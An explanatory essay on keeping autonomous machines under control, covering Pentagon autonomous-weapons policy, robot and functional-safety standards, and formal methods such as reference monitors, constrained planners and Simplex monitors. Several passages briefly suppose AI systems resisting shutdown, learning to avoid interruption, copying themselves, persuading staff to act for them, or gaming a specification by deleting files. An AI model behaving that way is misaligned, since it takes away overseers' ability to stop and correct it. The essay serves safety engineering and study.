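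U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time that fits what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek new input from the operator before continuing. For example, suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy a radar within 20 minutes, and the crew switches the radar off. When the time is up, the munition should end its search or request operator input before continuing.

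The department also had to test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". After the first operational tests, any change to the system required new tests to check that the change had not weakened critical safety features. Testers also had to identify any new operating states and examine the weapon's behavior in each. These requirements suit software that engineers update occasionally, but a weapon that kept learning in the field might change faster than testers could retest it.

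Senior review was the strictest requirement. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Three groups were exempt and went through ordinary procurement:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that a human supervises, when they defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets
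- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming

The second exemption from the directive's strictest check fits air defenses such as the Patriot missile system, which had already shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, killing crew members.

If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive every requirement of the senior review except the legal one. The directive did not cover cyber operations or unarmed vehicles, so it did not apply to a learning system that plans supply routes or breaks into computer networks.

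The department seems to have made little use of the review. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites a department spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The Congressional Research Service reported the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through it. The department may have been building nothing that needed review, or programs may have kept their designs within the exemptions. Asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

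### "Governable" and the 2023 reissue

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed five principles for military AI. Under the "governable" principle, AI systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption. A person or an automatic mechanism should be able to disengage or switch off a deployed system that escalates a conflict or otherwise behaves in unintended ways.

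The shorter version the department adopted in February 2020 no longer mentions who or what switches the system off. Neither version addresses corrigibility, that is, whether a system might act to keep people from switching it off.

A department directive has to be renewed or canceled within ten years. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text in January 2023 and made the five principles binding for AI in weapons. Several other changes matter for controlling a learning machine:

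- A weapon must now stay within the intended area as well as the intended time. If it can't, it must stop or "obtain" new operator input, where the 2012 text had "seek". A weapon that asks and hears nothing has sought input but has not obtained it.
- Safety engineering must follow MIL-STD-882E, which the 2012 directive did not mention. The 2021 precepts did not become binding in the same way.
- Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that this is fast enough to correct unintended behavior.
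- A weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

A new working group advises on which weapons need senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are now also exempt from that review when they defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels or protect a base from a position outside it.

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost communications. The 2023 version dropped this requirement. Part of the protection remains because the exemption from senior review now covers only weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would therefore need senior review, unless another exemption applied. The old rule also remains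 as advice in the 2021 guide.

The new waiver clause no longer makes an exception for legal review, but another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of these weapons.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version explains what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. The organization prefers "meaningful human control" and criticized the department for deleting several references to "control" in 2023. It also noted that the department had earlier promised to "ensure" that weapons are robust but now wants "sufficient confidence" that they are.

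US officials have defended the flexible wording. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. In 2023 an unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that removing it put the focus on the judgment requirement.

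The officials have a point about flexibility, since a fixed rule that suited a ship's crew with a few seconds to stop a missile would not suit a drone operator who can watch a building for hours. But someone has to apply a flexible standard in public, or at least record how it applied in past cases. Senior review was the natural place for that, and as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it. "Meaningful human control" would not solve the problem either, since "meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate".

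The critics are less convincing when they also object to the new definition of "unintended engagement". In 2012 the term meant force that damaged people or things that operators had not meant to target. In 2023 it came to mean force used against such people or things. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out indirect harm to civilians, but the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. The official maintained that the department had meant to broaden the term.

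The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons may cause more practical trouble than the word "appropriate", because it determines which weapons need senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The 2023 directive adds that a whole class, such as one model of tank, is not a specific target group. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones find and attack them one by one, it is unclear whether a human still selected those targets.

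Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how people choose to use it. The Altius drone, made by the defense company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in the field an operator has made the final decision to attack. If only policy requires the operator's consent, a change of orders could make the same drone an autonomous weapon.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

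In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum telling the government to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and warfare, as *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09.

Some Democrats in Congress feared that the update would weaken human oversight. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official replied that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The written policy is less strict than that, since both the 2012 and 2023 versions provide for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input.

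The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would put the directive's judgment clause into law, barring the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, make some of the directive's testing rules law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself. But the bill copies the phrase about human judgment without defining it, so the old argument over its meaning would continue. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

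Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about the update because he expected the military to want reliable weapons, but he still favored a law making humans central to decisions about using force.

As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued the new directive, and the January 2023 text is the latest confirmed version. Meanwhile, the department is setting up a command for the weapons the directive governs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for the command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

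## What robot and functional-safety standards required

On 25 January 1979, a robot at a Ford casting plant killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. The one-ton machine was fetching parts from storage racks too slowly, so Williams climbed into a rack to help. The robot kept going, and its arm struck him in the head. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family claimed in court that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes a similar death in 1981, when a malfunctioning robot at Kawasaki Heavy Industries killed Kenji Urada, who had gone to inspect it.

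In both cases, a worker entered the space a machine moved through because the machine was slow or faulty. American industry published a national robot safety standard in 1986, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed with ISO 10218 in 1992. The deaths were an obvious motive, though probably not the only one, since companies that sell robots abroad also benefit from common rules.

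The standards limit the robot's energy and speed, set a minimum distance between it and people, and restrict access to the space around it. A fence with a switch on the gate protects people in the same way whether the robot is welding correctly, running a faulty program or following a plan that nobody intended.

### Three ways to stop

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of the rules for robot makers, distinguishes emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A safety device, such as a scanner that detects someone at the gate, triggers a protective stop. A normal stop is part of everyday operation.

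IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Needs no help from the robot's controller | The robot may coast or swing off its path until the brakes hold it |
| 1 | Stays on while the robot slows down, then goes off | The robot stops smoothly along its path | The controller has to work properly during the slowdown |
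| 2 | Stays on after the robot has stopped | The motors can hold a load, and work resumes quickly | A fault can set the robot moving again |

Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1. For an arm swinging a 20-kilogram casting, category 1 is often safer, because a sudden loss of power could throw the casting or strain the brakes. But category 1 relies briefly on the controller, which may have caused the emergency. Engineers can remove this dependence with a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, one second, whether or not the arm has slowed. Category 2 suits some protective stops if a separate safety function checks that the robot is standing still.

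### Calculating a safe distance

A stop function protects people only if the machine stops before they reach it. Until 2024, engineers calculated the minimum distance between a safety device and the danger with the formula

S = K × T + C

Here *S* is the distance in millimeters, *K* is a person's approach speed, and *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe. *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the device before it detects them.

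Suppose a light curtain guards a robot that takes half a second to stop. The standard assumes a person walks at 1,600 millimeters per second, so they would cover 800 mm in that time (*K* × *T*, or 1,600 × 0.5). If an arm could reach 850 mm through the beams before they detected it, the curtain would have to stand at least 1,650 mm from the robot. Cutting the stopping time to 0.3 seconds would let the curtain stand 320 mm closer.

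The formula changed in November 2024, when ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced the 2010 edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by a maker of safety equipment, gives the new version:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

The reaching distance D<sub>DS</sub> is the old *C* renamed, as the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation confirms, although engineers now calculate it in more detail. *Z* is an extra margin for things like measurement error and worn brakes. The speeds are 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a moving hand or arm. If the faster speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the slower one, but the result must be at least 500 mm. No distance may be less than 100 mm. The first term in the example is therefore still 800 mm.

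*T* is the sum of the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time, and a tolerance. An engineer who measures *T* has to use the longest of ten measurements.

The 2024 edition also covers machines that move toward people. If the robot's speed is *v*, its braking is constant at *d*, and it doesn't accelerate before braking, it travels a further

v × T − (d / 2) × t²

where *t* is the braking time. Take the warehouse robot from earlier, driving at 1,500 mm/s. Its scanner and safety controller need 0.1 seconds to respond, and braking at 3,000 mm/s² takes another 0.5 seconds, so *T* is 0.6 seconds. The robot covers 900 − 375 = 525 mm before it stops. A person walking toward it covers 960 mm in the same time. The scanner must therefore detect people at least 1,485 mm away, plus the allowances for reach and error.

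This result depends on assumptions about people as well as machines. The ISO standard leaves out running, jumping and falling, and protects only people aged 14 and over. A worker running at 4,000 mm/s would cover two meters in the half second the first robot takes to stop.

### Robots that work beside people

Fences are useless when a robot hands someone a part. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with four ways for people and robots to share a space:

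- the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area
- a person guides it by hand
- it slows down or stops to keep its distance
- it may touch people, but only gently

The last method, power and force limiting, requires numerical limits on how hard a robot may press or hit a person. ISO derived its limits partly from research into when volunteers began to feel pain. A robot may press on a person's chest with a steady force of up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, or hit it with a brief peak of up to 280 newtons.

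To turn a force into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring between two masses. All the energy of the collision goes into compressing the spring, so

½ × μ × v² = F² / (2 × k), and therefore v = F / √(μ × k)

Here *F* is the permitted force and *k* is the stiffness of the body part, 25,000 newtons per meter for the chest. The combined mass *μ* comes from 1/μ = 1/m<sub>H</sub> + 1/m<sub>R</sub>, where m<sub>H</sub> is 40 kilograms for the person's upper body and m<sub>R</sub> is the robot's load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load, m<sub>R</sub> is 15 kilograms, so *μ* is about 10.9 kilograms and the speed limit is about 0.54 meters per second. With a 20-kilogram load, the limit drops to about 0.43 meters per second.

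A force limit alone would still allow a robot arm to carry a knife, so the standards also limit pressure. Engineers can check only whether a particular application, including the tool, the workpiece and the people nearby, is safe, so ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the 2025 edition.

ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants, wearable machines that help people walk, and machines that carry people. Unusually, it treats a robot's own wrong decision as a hazard. Designers can make the decision more reliable or limit the harm from a wrong one. For example, if a servant robot might hand its user a scalding pan, they can train it to recognize hot pans or build a gripper that won't hold anything above 45°C, which works regardless of why the robot chose the pan.

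The British Standards Institution (BSI) went beyond physical injury with BS 8611, a voluntary guide it published in 2016 and revised in 2023. The guide introduces "ethical hazards", possible sources of harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. The 2016 list includes deception, addiction to robots and self-learning systems that exceed their remit. The last of these is close to a concern of alignment researchers, but naming it as a hazard doesn't show a designer how to detect it in advance.

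### What a safety integrity level promises

A separation distance is safe only if the stop function works. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets out how reliable such a function must be using safety integrity levels (SILs), which depend on how much risk the function has to remove. Engineers measure reliability one way for functions needed less than about once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and another way for those in frequent or constant use.

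| Level | Chance of failure when needed, for rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or constant use | Average time between dangerous failures, at the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
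| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required a robot's stop function to meet SIL 2, or an equivalent level in another standard, and the function had to keep working after any single hardware fault. Dangerous failures at SIL 2 are rare in any one robot, but a fleet of 1,000 running around the clock accumulates 8.76 million hours a year. Its owner should expect between one and nine dangerous failures of the stop function each year. A failure hurts someone only if they need the stop before anyone has noticed the fault.

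Testing can't establish failure rates this low for a new design. To be 95% confident that a function fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would have to run it for about three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years for one machine. For hardware, they can calculate the overall rate from the known failure rates of the parts. Software has no comparable rates, a limit the Pentagon's system safety standard also recognizes. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for developing software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels.

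According to CASS (2023), a guide to assessing software against the standard, carefully structured ordinary language may be enough for writing software requirements at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 3, the standard highly recommends semi-formal methods such as state diagrams, and developers should be able to trace each software requirement back to a system requirement. At SIL 4, it also highly recommends formal methods, which express the requirements in mathematics.

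### The advice on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence appears in a table of techniques for designing the structure of safety software. The draft of the standard by IEC (1997) contains these rows, along with many others:

| Technique or measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bag techniques | --- | R | R | R |
| Artificial intelligence - fault correction | --- | NR | NR | NR |
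| Dynamic reconfiguration | --- | NR | NR | NR |

"R" means recommended, and a dash means no recommendation for or against. "NR" means the technique is "positively not recommended". A developer who uses it anyway should explain the reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor.

The AI row covers one technique, using AI to correct faults in safety-related software. In 1997 this probably meant a program that diagnosed faults with rules written by experts. The entry is not a ban, and it doesn't apply to a learned route planner if a separate safety function protects people from the robot. People often read the row too broadly. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the chip maker's blog, presents it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. But the post also quotes another part of the 2010 edition, under which AI may support supervisory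 actions "in a very efficient way".

The same table discourages using AI to correct faults but recommends a "safety bag", a run-time monitor of the kind that engineers now put around learned controllers.

The standard's general demands on software are a bigger obstacle to using a neural network as a safety function than the row that mentions AI. Developers are expected to specify what their software should do and analyze how it does it. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the standard's techniques don't handle "black box" software whose workings nobody can analyze. A safety function that keeps learning in service may also count as dynamic reconfiguration, which is also rated "NR" from SIL 2 upward.

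### Where the standards stand now

ISO replaced both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, but the new one requires more than 20, including limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements and absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, though Machine Design expects that specification to become its own standard eventually.

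The scope remains narrow. ISO assumes a workplace with adult workers and no members of the public. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that the part on robot applications excludes military, medical, household and public service robots. The Pentagon's weapon-safety precepts cover some of these excluded uses. ISO has been working on a broader standard for service robots to replace ISO 13482, but it is unconfirmed whether the replacement is in force.

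On AI, ISO and IEC published a joint technical report in 2024, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can apply the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but extra methods, such as more testing, can fill the gap.
- Class III: nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

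Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The report also considers what the AI does. If a neural network in the warehouse robot recognizes people and triggers the brakes, it is part of a safety function, and under the report's example scheme it may learn only during development. If the network only plans routes, and the scanner and brakes are separate enough that it can't affect them, it may keep learning while the robot is in use. The military guide's rule about keeping learned software apart from safety-critical software follows the same reasoning.

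The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests using conventional software for the safety function, either to take over from the AI or to switch off the power. Another option is a "safety cage" that keeps the AI's actions within fixed limits. If those limits are too tight, the machine behaves like the limiter and adding AI brings no benefit.

The joint report contains no binding requirements, but Ladkin warns that courts may still treat it as a statement of how engineers ought to work. He also thinks it describes AI systems too narrowly, as a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. In NASA's experimental adaptive flight controls, by contrast, a neural network helped determine the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces and engines. The objection is fair, although prediction is only one example in the report, and Ladkin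 says he didn't examine any others.

A third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is almost ready. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalog entry that does not yet list the edition as published. The new scope explicitly mentions AI. In one draft posted by BSI, the standard applies to Class I technology, and to Class II if developers also meet the requirements in a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of the software part also mentions Class III, but BSI's copy is unclear about whether the standard applies to it. The 2024 report described the old row on fault correction as under review, and its survival is unconfirmed.

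The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a standard on fail-safe design, IEEE 7009, which grew out of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that it launched in 2016. IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and published the standard in July 2024 (IEEE, 2024). The standard is meant to give developers, users and regulators practical methods for building mechanisms that make autonomous systems fail safely.

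According to one abstract, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* would include procedures for measuring and certifying how safely a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong". Such a scale would let buyers compare two robots, or two versions of the same software. But IEEE's summary of the published standard doesn't mention the scale, so the working group may have dropped or softened the idea. IEEE approved a follow-on project in November 2024.

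### What engineers gain by ignoring the machine's goals

If the warehouse robot's scanner and brakes run on a separate controller, the calculated distance is valid whether the route planner has a bug, has caught a virus or has learned to avoid interruptions because training rewarded it for delivering boxes. To calculate the distance, engineers need the robot's top speed, braking and response time. An assessor can check all three with simple instruments, but nobody can yet measure a robot's goals that way. This is an advantage over methods that depend on understanding a learning system's goals, and it would remain one even if the system became much more capable, as long as the system couldn't interfere with the scanner or the brakes.

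The method protects people only from the harms that the engineers have listed. The robot could stay within every limit on speed and distance and still stack boxes in front of the emergency stop button, which would take away one of the workers' ways to stop it. ISO's rules require emergency stops to be within reach, but an inspector who checks this at installation won't see where the robot stacks boxes a month later.

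Engineers also need to know what a safe state is and where the danger begins, and both are hard to define for a software agent. Suppose a company's purchasing agent starts placing 20 bad orders a minute, and staff take half an hour to notice and revoke its access. Multiplying speed by response time, as in the distance formula, gives 600 orders. The company can't convert that into a safe distance, because a single order could be ruinous even if the rest were harmless. Switching the agent off may not be a safe state either, because it doesn't cancel the orders already placed.

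The company could create a boundary, such as a cap on the agent's spending or an hour's delay on each order. These limits are sensible, but they work only for actions that someone has recognized as dangerous, and a cap low enough to prevent every bad order would also block many good ones. If the agent can copy itself to another computer or persuade an employee to order on its behalf, cutting the power to the original machine no longer puts the system in a safe state.

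## Mathematical proofs that a learning machine stays within limits

A mathematical proof can cover every order a purchasing agent might place, including those that testers wouldn't think to try, as long as the agent and its surroundings behave like the model in the proof. Several researchers who worked on such proofs before 2020 had US military funding, and the earliest of them were worried about people rather than machines.

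### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that no commercially available system could do this safely. The danger was a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system and read secret files. Guards and fences don't stop such a user, who is already allowed to use the computer.

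Teams of friendly attackers, known as "tiger teams", had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson still considered them a poor test, because when a team fails to get in, the system's security remains unknown. The panel wanted a design that someone could prove secure.

Its answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a table of permissions. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

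- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system did something on the user's behalf, such as reading a disk. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

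To establish that a system is secure, engineers prove that the model is secure and show that the program on the real machine corresponds to the model. These steps do not cover stolen passwords, tapped lines or broken hardware, which Anderson left to other methods.

A learned agent with a computer account could take the place of Anderson's malicious user, since the same checks apply no matter who or what wrote the program. In this respect his threat model is closer to alignment research than most of what the weapon-safety offices wrote decades later. But a reference monitor only limits what a program can access. If a purchasing agent has permission to place orders, the monitor will allow a ruinous one.

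### Turning "do no harm" into constraints

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to define harm for the "softbots" they were building, software agents that carry out commands on a computer. The Office of Naval Research partly funded their work. The title comes from Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup. Alignment researchers would now call this specification gaming.

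The softbot uses a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of constraint. Call the situation when the order arrives W₀, and the situations after each of the *n* actions W₁ to Wₙ. For any condition C:

- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C holds in W₀, it must hold in every situation from W₁ to Wₙ.
- **restore(C)**: if C holds in W₀, it must hold again in Wₙ, unless the order itself requires otherwise.

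The softbot never violates a dont-disturb constraint, even to carry out an order, but it will violate a restore constraint if it can't carry out the order any other way. For example, it won't free disk space if that requires deleting documents that aren't backed up, but it will leave a file uncompressed if the order requires it.

Suppose the dont-disturb constraint is that every file must be either on the backup tape or still on the disk, and the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before adding any action to the plan, it compares the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting the paper breaks the constraint unless the paper is on tape. The planner has four possible responses to such a conflict:

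1. Keep the action if its effect was already true at the start, for example because the file was already gone.
2. If the action does harm only under some condition, plan to make that condition false first.
3. Plan to satisfy the constraint in another way, here by backing up the paper.
4. Drop the action and look for a different plan.

The paper exists, and deletion always removes it, so the planner must back it up or drop the action. This check is quick, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

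Comparing everything with W₀ also means that an agent can always satisfy its constraints, if necessary by doing nothing, because they forbid only new violations. If constraints instead required conditions to be true, two of them could contradict each other, and no program can decide in general whether a set of constraints contains a contradiction.

However, the constraint doesn't protect a document that the user starts writing after giving the order, because that document did not exist in W₀. Weld and Etzioni excluded such cases by assuming that the agent knows everything about the initial situation, that nothing changes except through its own actions, and that every action has exactly the predicted effects. These assumptions don't hold on any shared computer, and Weld and Etzioni named weakening them as the most important open problem.

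Restore constraints give a weaker guarantee. The planner first finds a way to carry out the order and only then adds the cleanup, so it may choose a plan that leaves a permanent mess even when a tidier plan was available. Weld and Etzioni made the least progress on the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. An agent that followed this rule might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

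### Plans that change after the proof

Weld and Etzioni's softbot makes plans but does not learn. In 2000, Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* extended their "call to arms" to agents that learn. Gordon worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, and the Office of Naval Research also funded her work. She addressed the problem that engineers can prove a plan safe before a mission, but the proof no longer applies once the agent changes the plan. One of her examples was antivirus software that evolves to fight viruses better and starts to behave like a virus.

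In Gordon's method, each plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states in which each action leads from one state to the next. A program called a "model checker" searches every state the plan can reach for violations of two kinds of rule. "Never" rules forbid an action or combination of actions, and "eventually" rules require some response to follow whenever a trigger occurs.

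Take a simple plan for the warehouse robot:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf | Wait | Shelf |
| Shelf | Pick up a box | Aisle |
| Aisle | Drive slowly | Desk |
| Aisle | Drive fast | Desk |
| Desk | Put down the box and return | Shelf |

The robot has no scanner at the back, so it must never reverse. It must also eventually put down every box it picks up. The plan obeys both rules because it contains no reversing, and after picking up a box, the robot can only take it to the desk and put it down.

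Now the robot learns that boxes topple when it drives fast, so it deletes fast driving from its possible actions. This change is safe without another check, because every series of actions that is still possible was possible before, and the model checker has already verified all of those.

Next, the robot learns that the desk is often busy, and adds "wait" as an action that keeps it in the aisle. It still never reverses, but it can now pick up a box and wait forever, which breaks the other rule. A human reviewer might easily have approved this change, because waiting sounds harmless.

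### Which changes preserve which rules

Gordon proved general versions of these results. Deleting a transition between states can only shrink the set of possible action sequences, so it preserves any rule that all the old sequences obeyed. A change is guaranteed to preserve "never" rules exactly when it makes no new state or action reachable. A change that can create a new endless repetition, such as waiting forever, is not guaranteed to preserve "eventually" rules.

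| Change to the plan | "Never" rules | "Eventually" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, or allow it in fewer cases | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move an action to another existing transition out of the same state | Preserved | Need checking |
| Make an action lead back to the current state | Preserved | Need checking |
| Move an action to a new transition | Need checking | Need checking |
| Add a transition, or allow it in more cases | Need checking | Need checking |

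The table applies to one agent, or to a team that shares a single plan. If each agent has its own plan, only the changes in the top row remain safe without a check. In Gordon's main example, a planetary mission, one rover collects samples, another carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. The carrier must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. Suppose the lander changes its plan and stays in its transmitting state at a point where it used to switch to receiving. This makes nothing new reachable in the lander's own plan, but the carrier still moves to its delivering state at that point, so it can now deliver during a transmission.

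The guarantee for deletions is limited because the proof counts only action sequences that go on forever. If the warehouse robot deleted "put down the box", it would get stuck at the desk with its first box. That sequence ends, so it isn't counted. The only sequence left is waiting at the shelf forever, which obeys the rule. Gordon ruled out such dead ends by assuming that every state has a next step, which the learning software has to ensure.

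### How fast the checks ran

Gordon timed the checks on randomly generated plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives a joint plan of 45 × 45 × 45 = 91,125 states. These are averages over 30 runs on a workstation of the time:

| Change | Rule | Full check | Fastest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect or add one transition | "Never" | 0.40 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Redirect or add one transition | "Eventually" | 0.77 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
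| Allow a transition in more cases | "Never" | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
| Allow a transition in more cases | "Eventually" | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

Gordon's headline result, a speedup of about half a billion times, comes from the bottom row. The quick test that produced it checks only the altered transition. By design, it never approves a change that breaks the rule, but half of its results on these plans were false alarms, as were a third on plans with 25 states per agent. Gordon replied that an agent could try a long series of other changes in less time than one full check would take. This is a fair point, but the agent would still lose some useful changes.

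The comparison also overstates the quick test's advantage. The full check took 48 minutes largely because it listed every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, and each one triggered a further search. The runs that redirected or added a transition had no violations, and a full check of the same kind took less than a second. For a change that turns out to be safe, the speedup is probably closer to 100,000-fold than to half a billion-fold, which is still enough for an agent that has to react quickly.

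The size of the joint plan is a more serious limit, since ten agents with 45 states each would have a joint plan of about 34 quadrillion states. The guarantees that need no check hold at any size, but they mostly cover changes that remove options, and agents usually learn in order to add them.

Gordon's rules can't express deadlines or probabilities either. For example, a robot required to put down its box "eventually" obeys the rule even if it takes a year. She also left open how an agent should repair a plan that fails the check, and which rules would best express Asimov's laws.

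### Simplex: proving the backup instead of the learner

Gordon considered the simpler method of letting the agent learn freely and blocking forbidden actions as they come up. She objected that nobody would know whether the plan still worked without the blocked action. The Simplex design, which *S3A* used against malware, meets this objection by keeping a simple, verified controller ready to take over from the complex one.

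The computer scientist Lui Sha described the design in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", according to his doctoral student Crenshaw (2008). The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with one derived from the older 747.

Often nobody can tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but engineers can work out whether the simple controller could still rescue the machine afterwards. The switching rule is therefore based on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller could rescue the machine. The complex controller may do anything inside that region, and the simple controller takes over just before the machine would leave it. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) requires engineers to verify the switching logic as well as the simple controller.

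Suppose a car is driving at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour) toward a line it must not cross. It keeps a steady speed until 0.1 seconds after the monitor intervenes, when its brakes begin to slow it at 5 m/s².

1. During the delay it travels 20 × 0.1 = 2 meters.
2. While braking it travels 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters.
3. The monitor must therefore take over at least 42 meters before the line.

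The distance would be 11 meters at 10 m/s and 93 meters at 30 m/s, so the boundary of the recoverable region depends on speed as well as position.

For more complicated machines, Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find the region with a "barrier certificate". This is a formula whose value can't rise above zero while the simple controller is in charge, and is above zero in every forbidden state. For the car, with speed *v* and remaining distance *d*, such a formula is

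B = v² / (2 × 5) − d

Beyond the line, *d* is negative, so B is positive. When the brakes start to work, *v* is 20 and *d* is 40, so B is zero. In each brief moment Δt of braking, *d* shrinks by v × Δt. The speed falls by 5 × Δt, so v² / 10 also shrinks by v × Δt. B therefore stays at zero, and the car stops exactly at the line.

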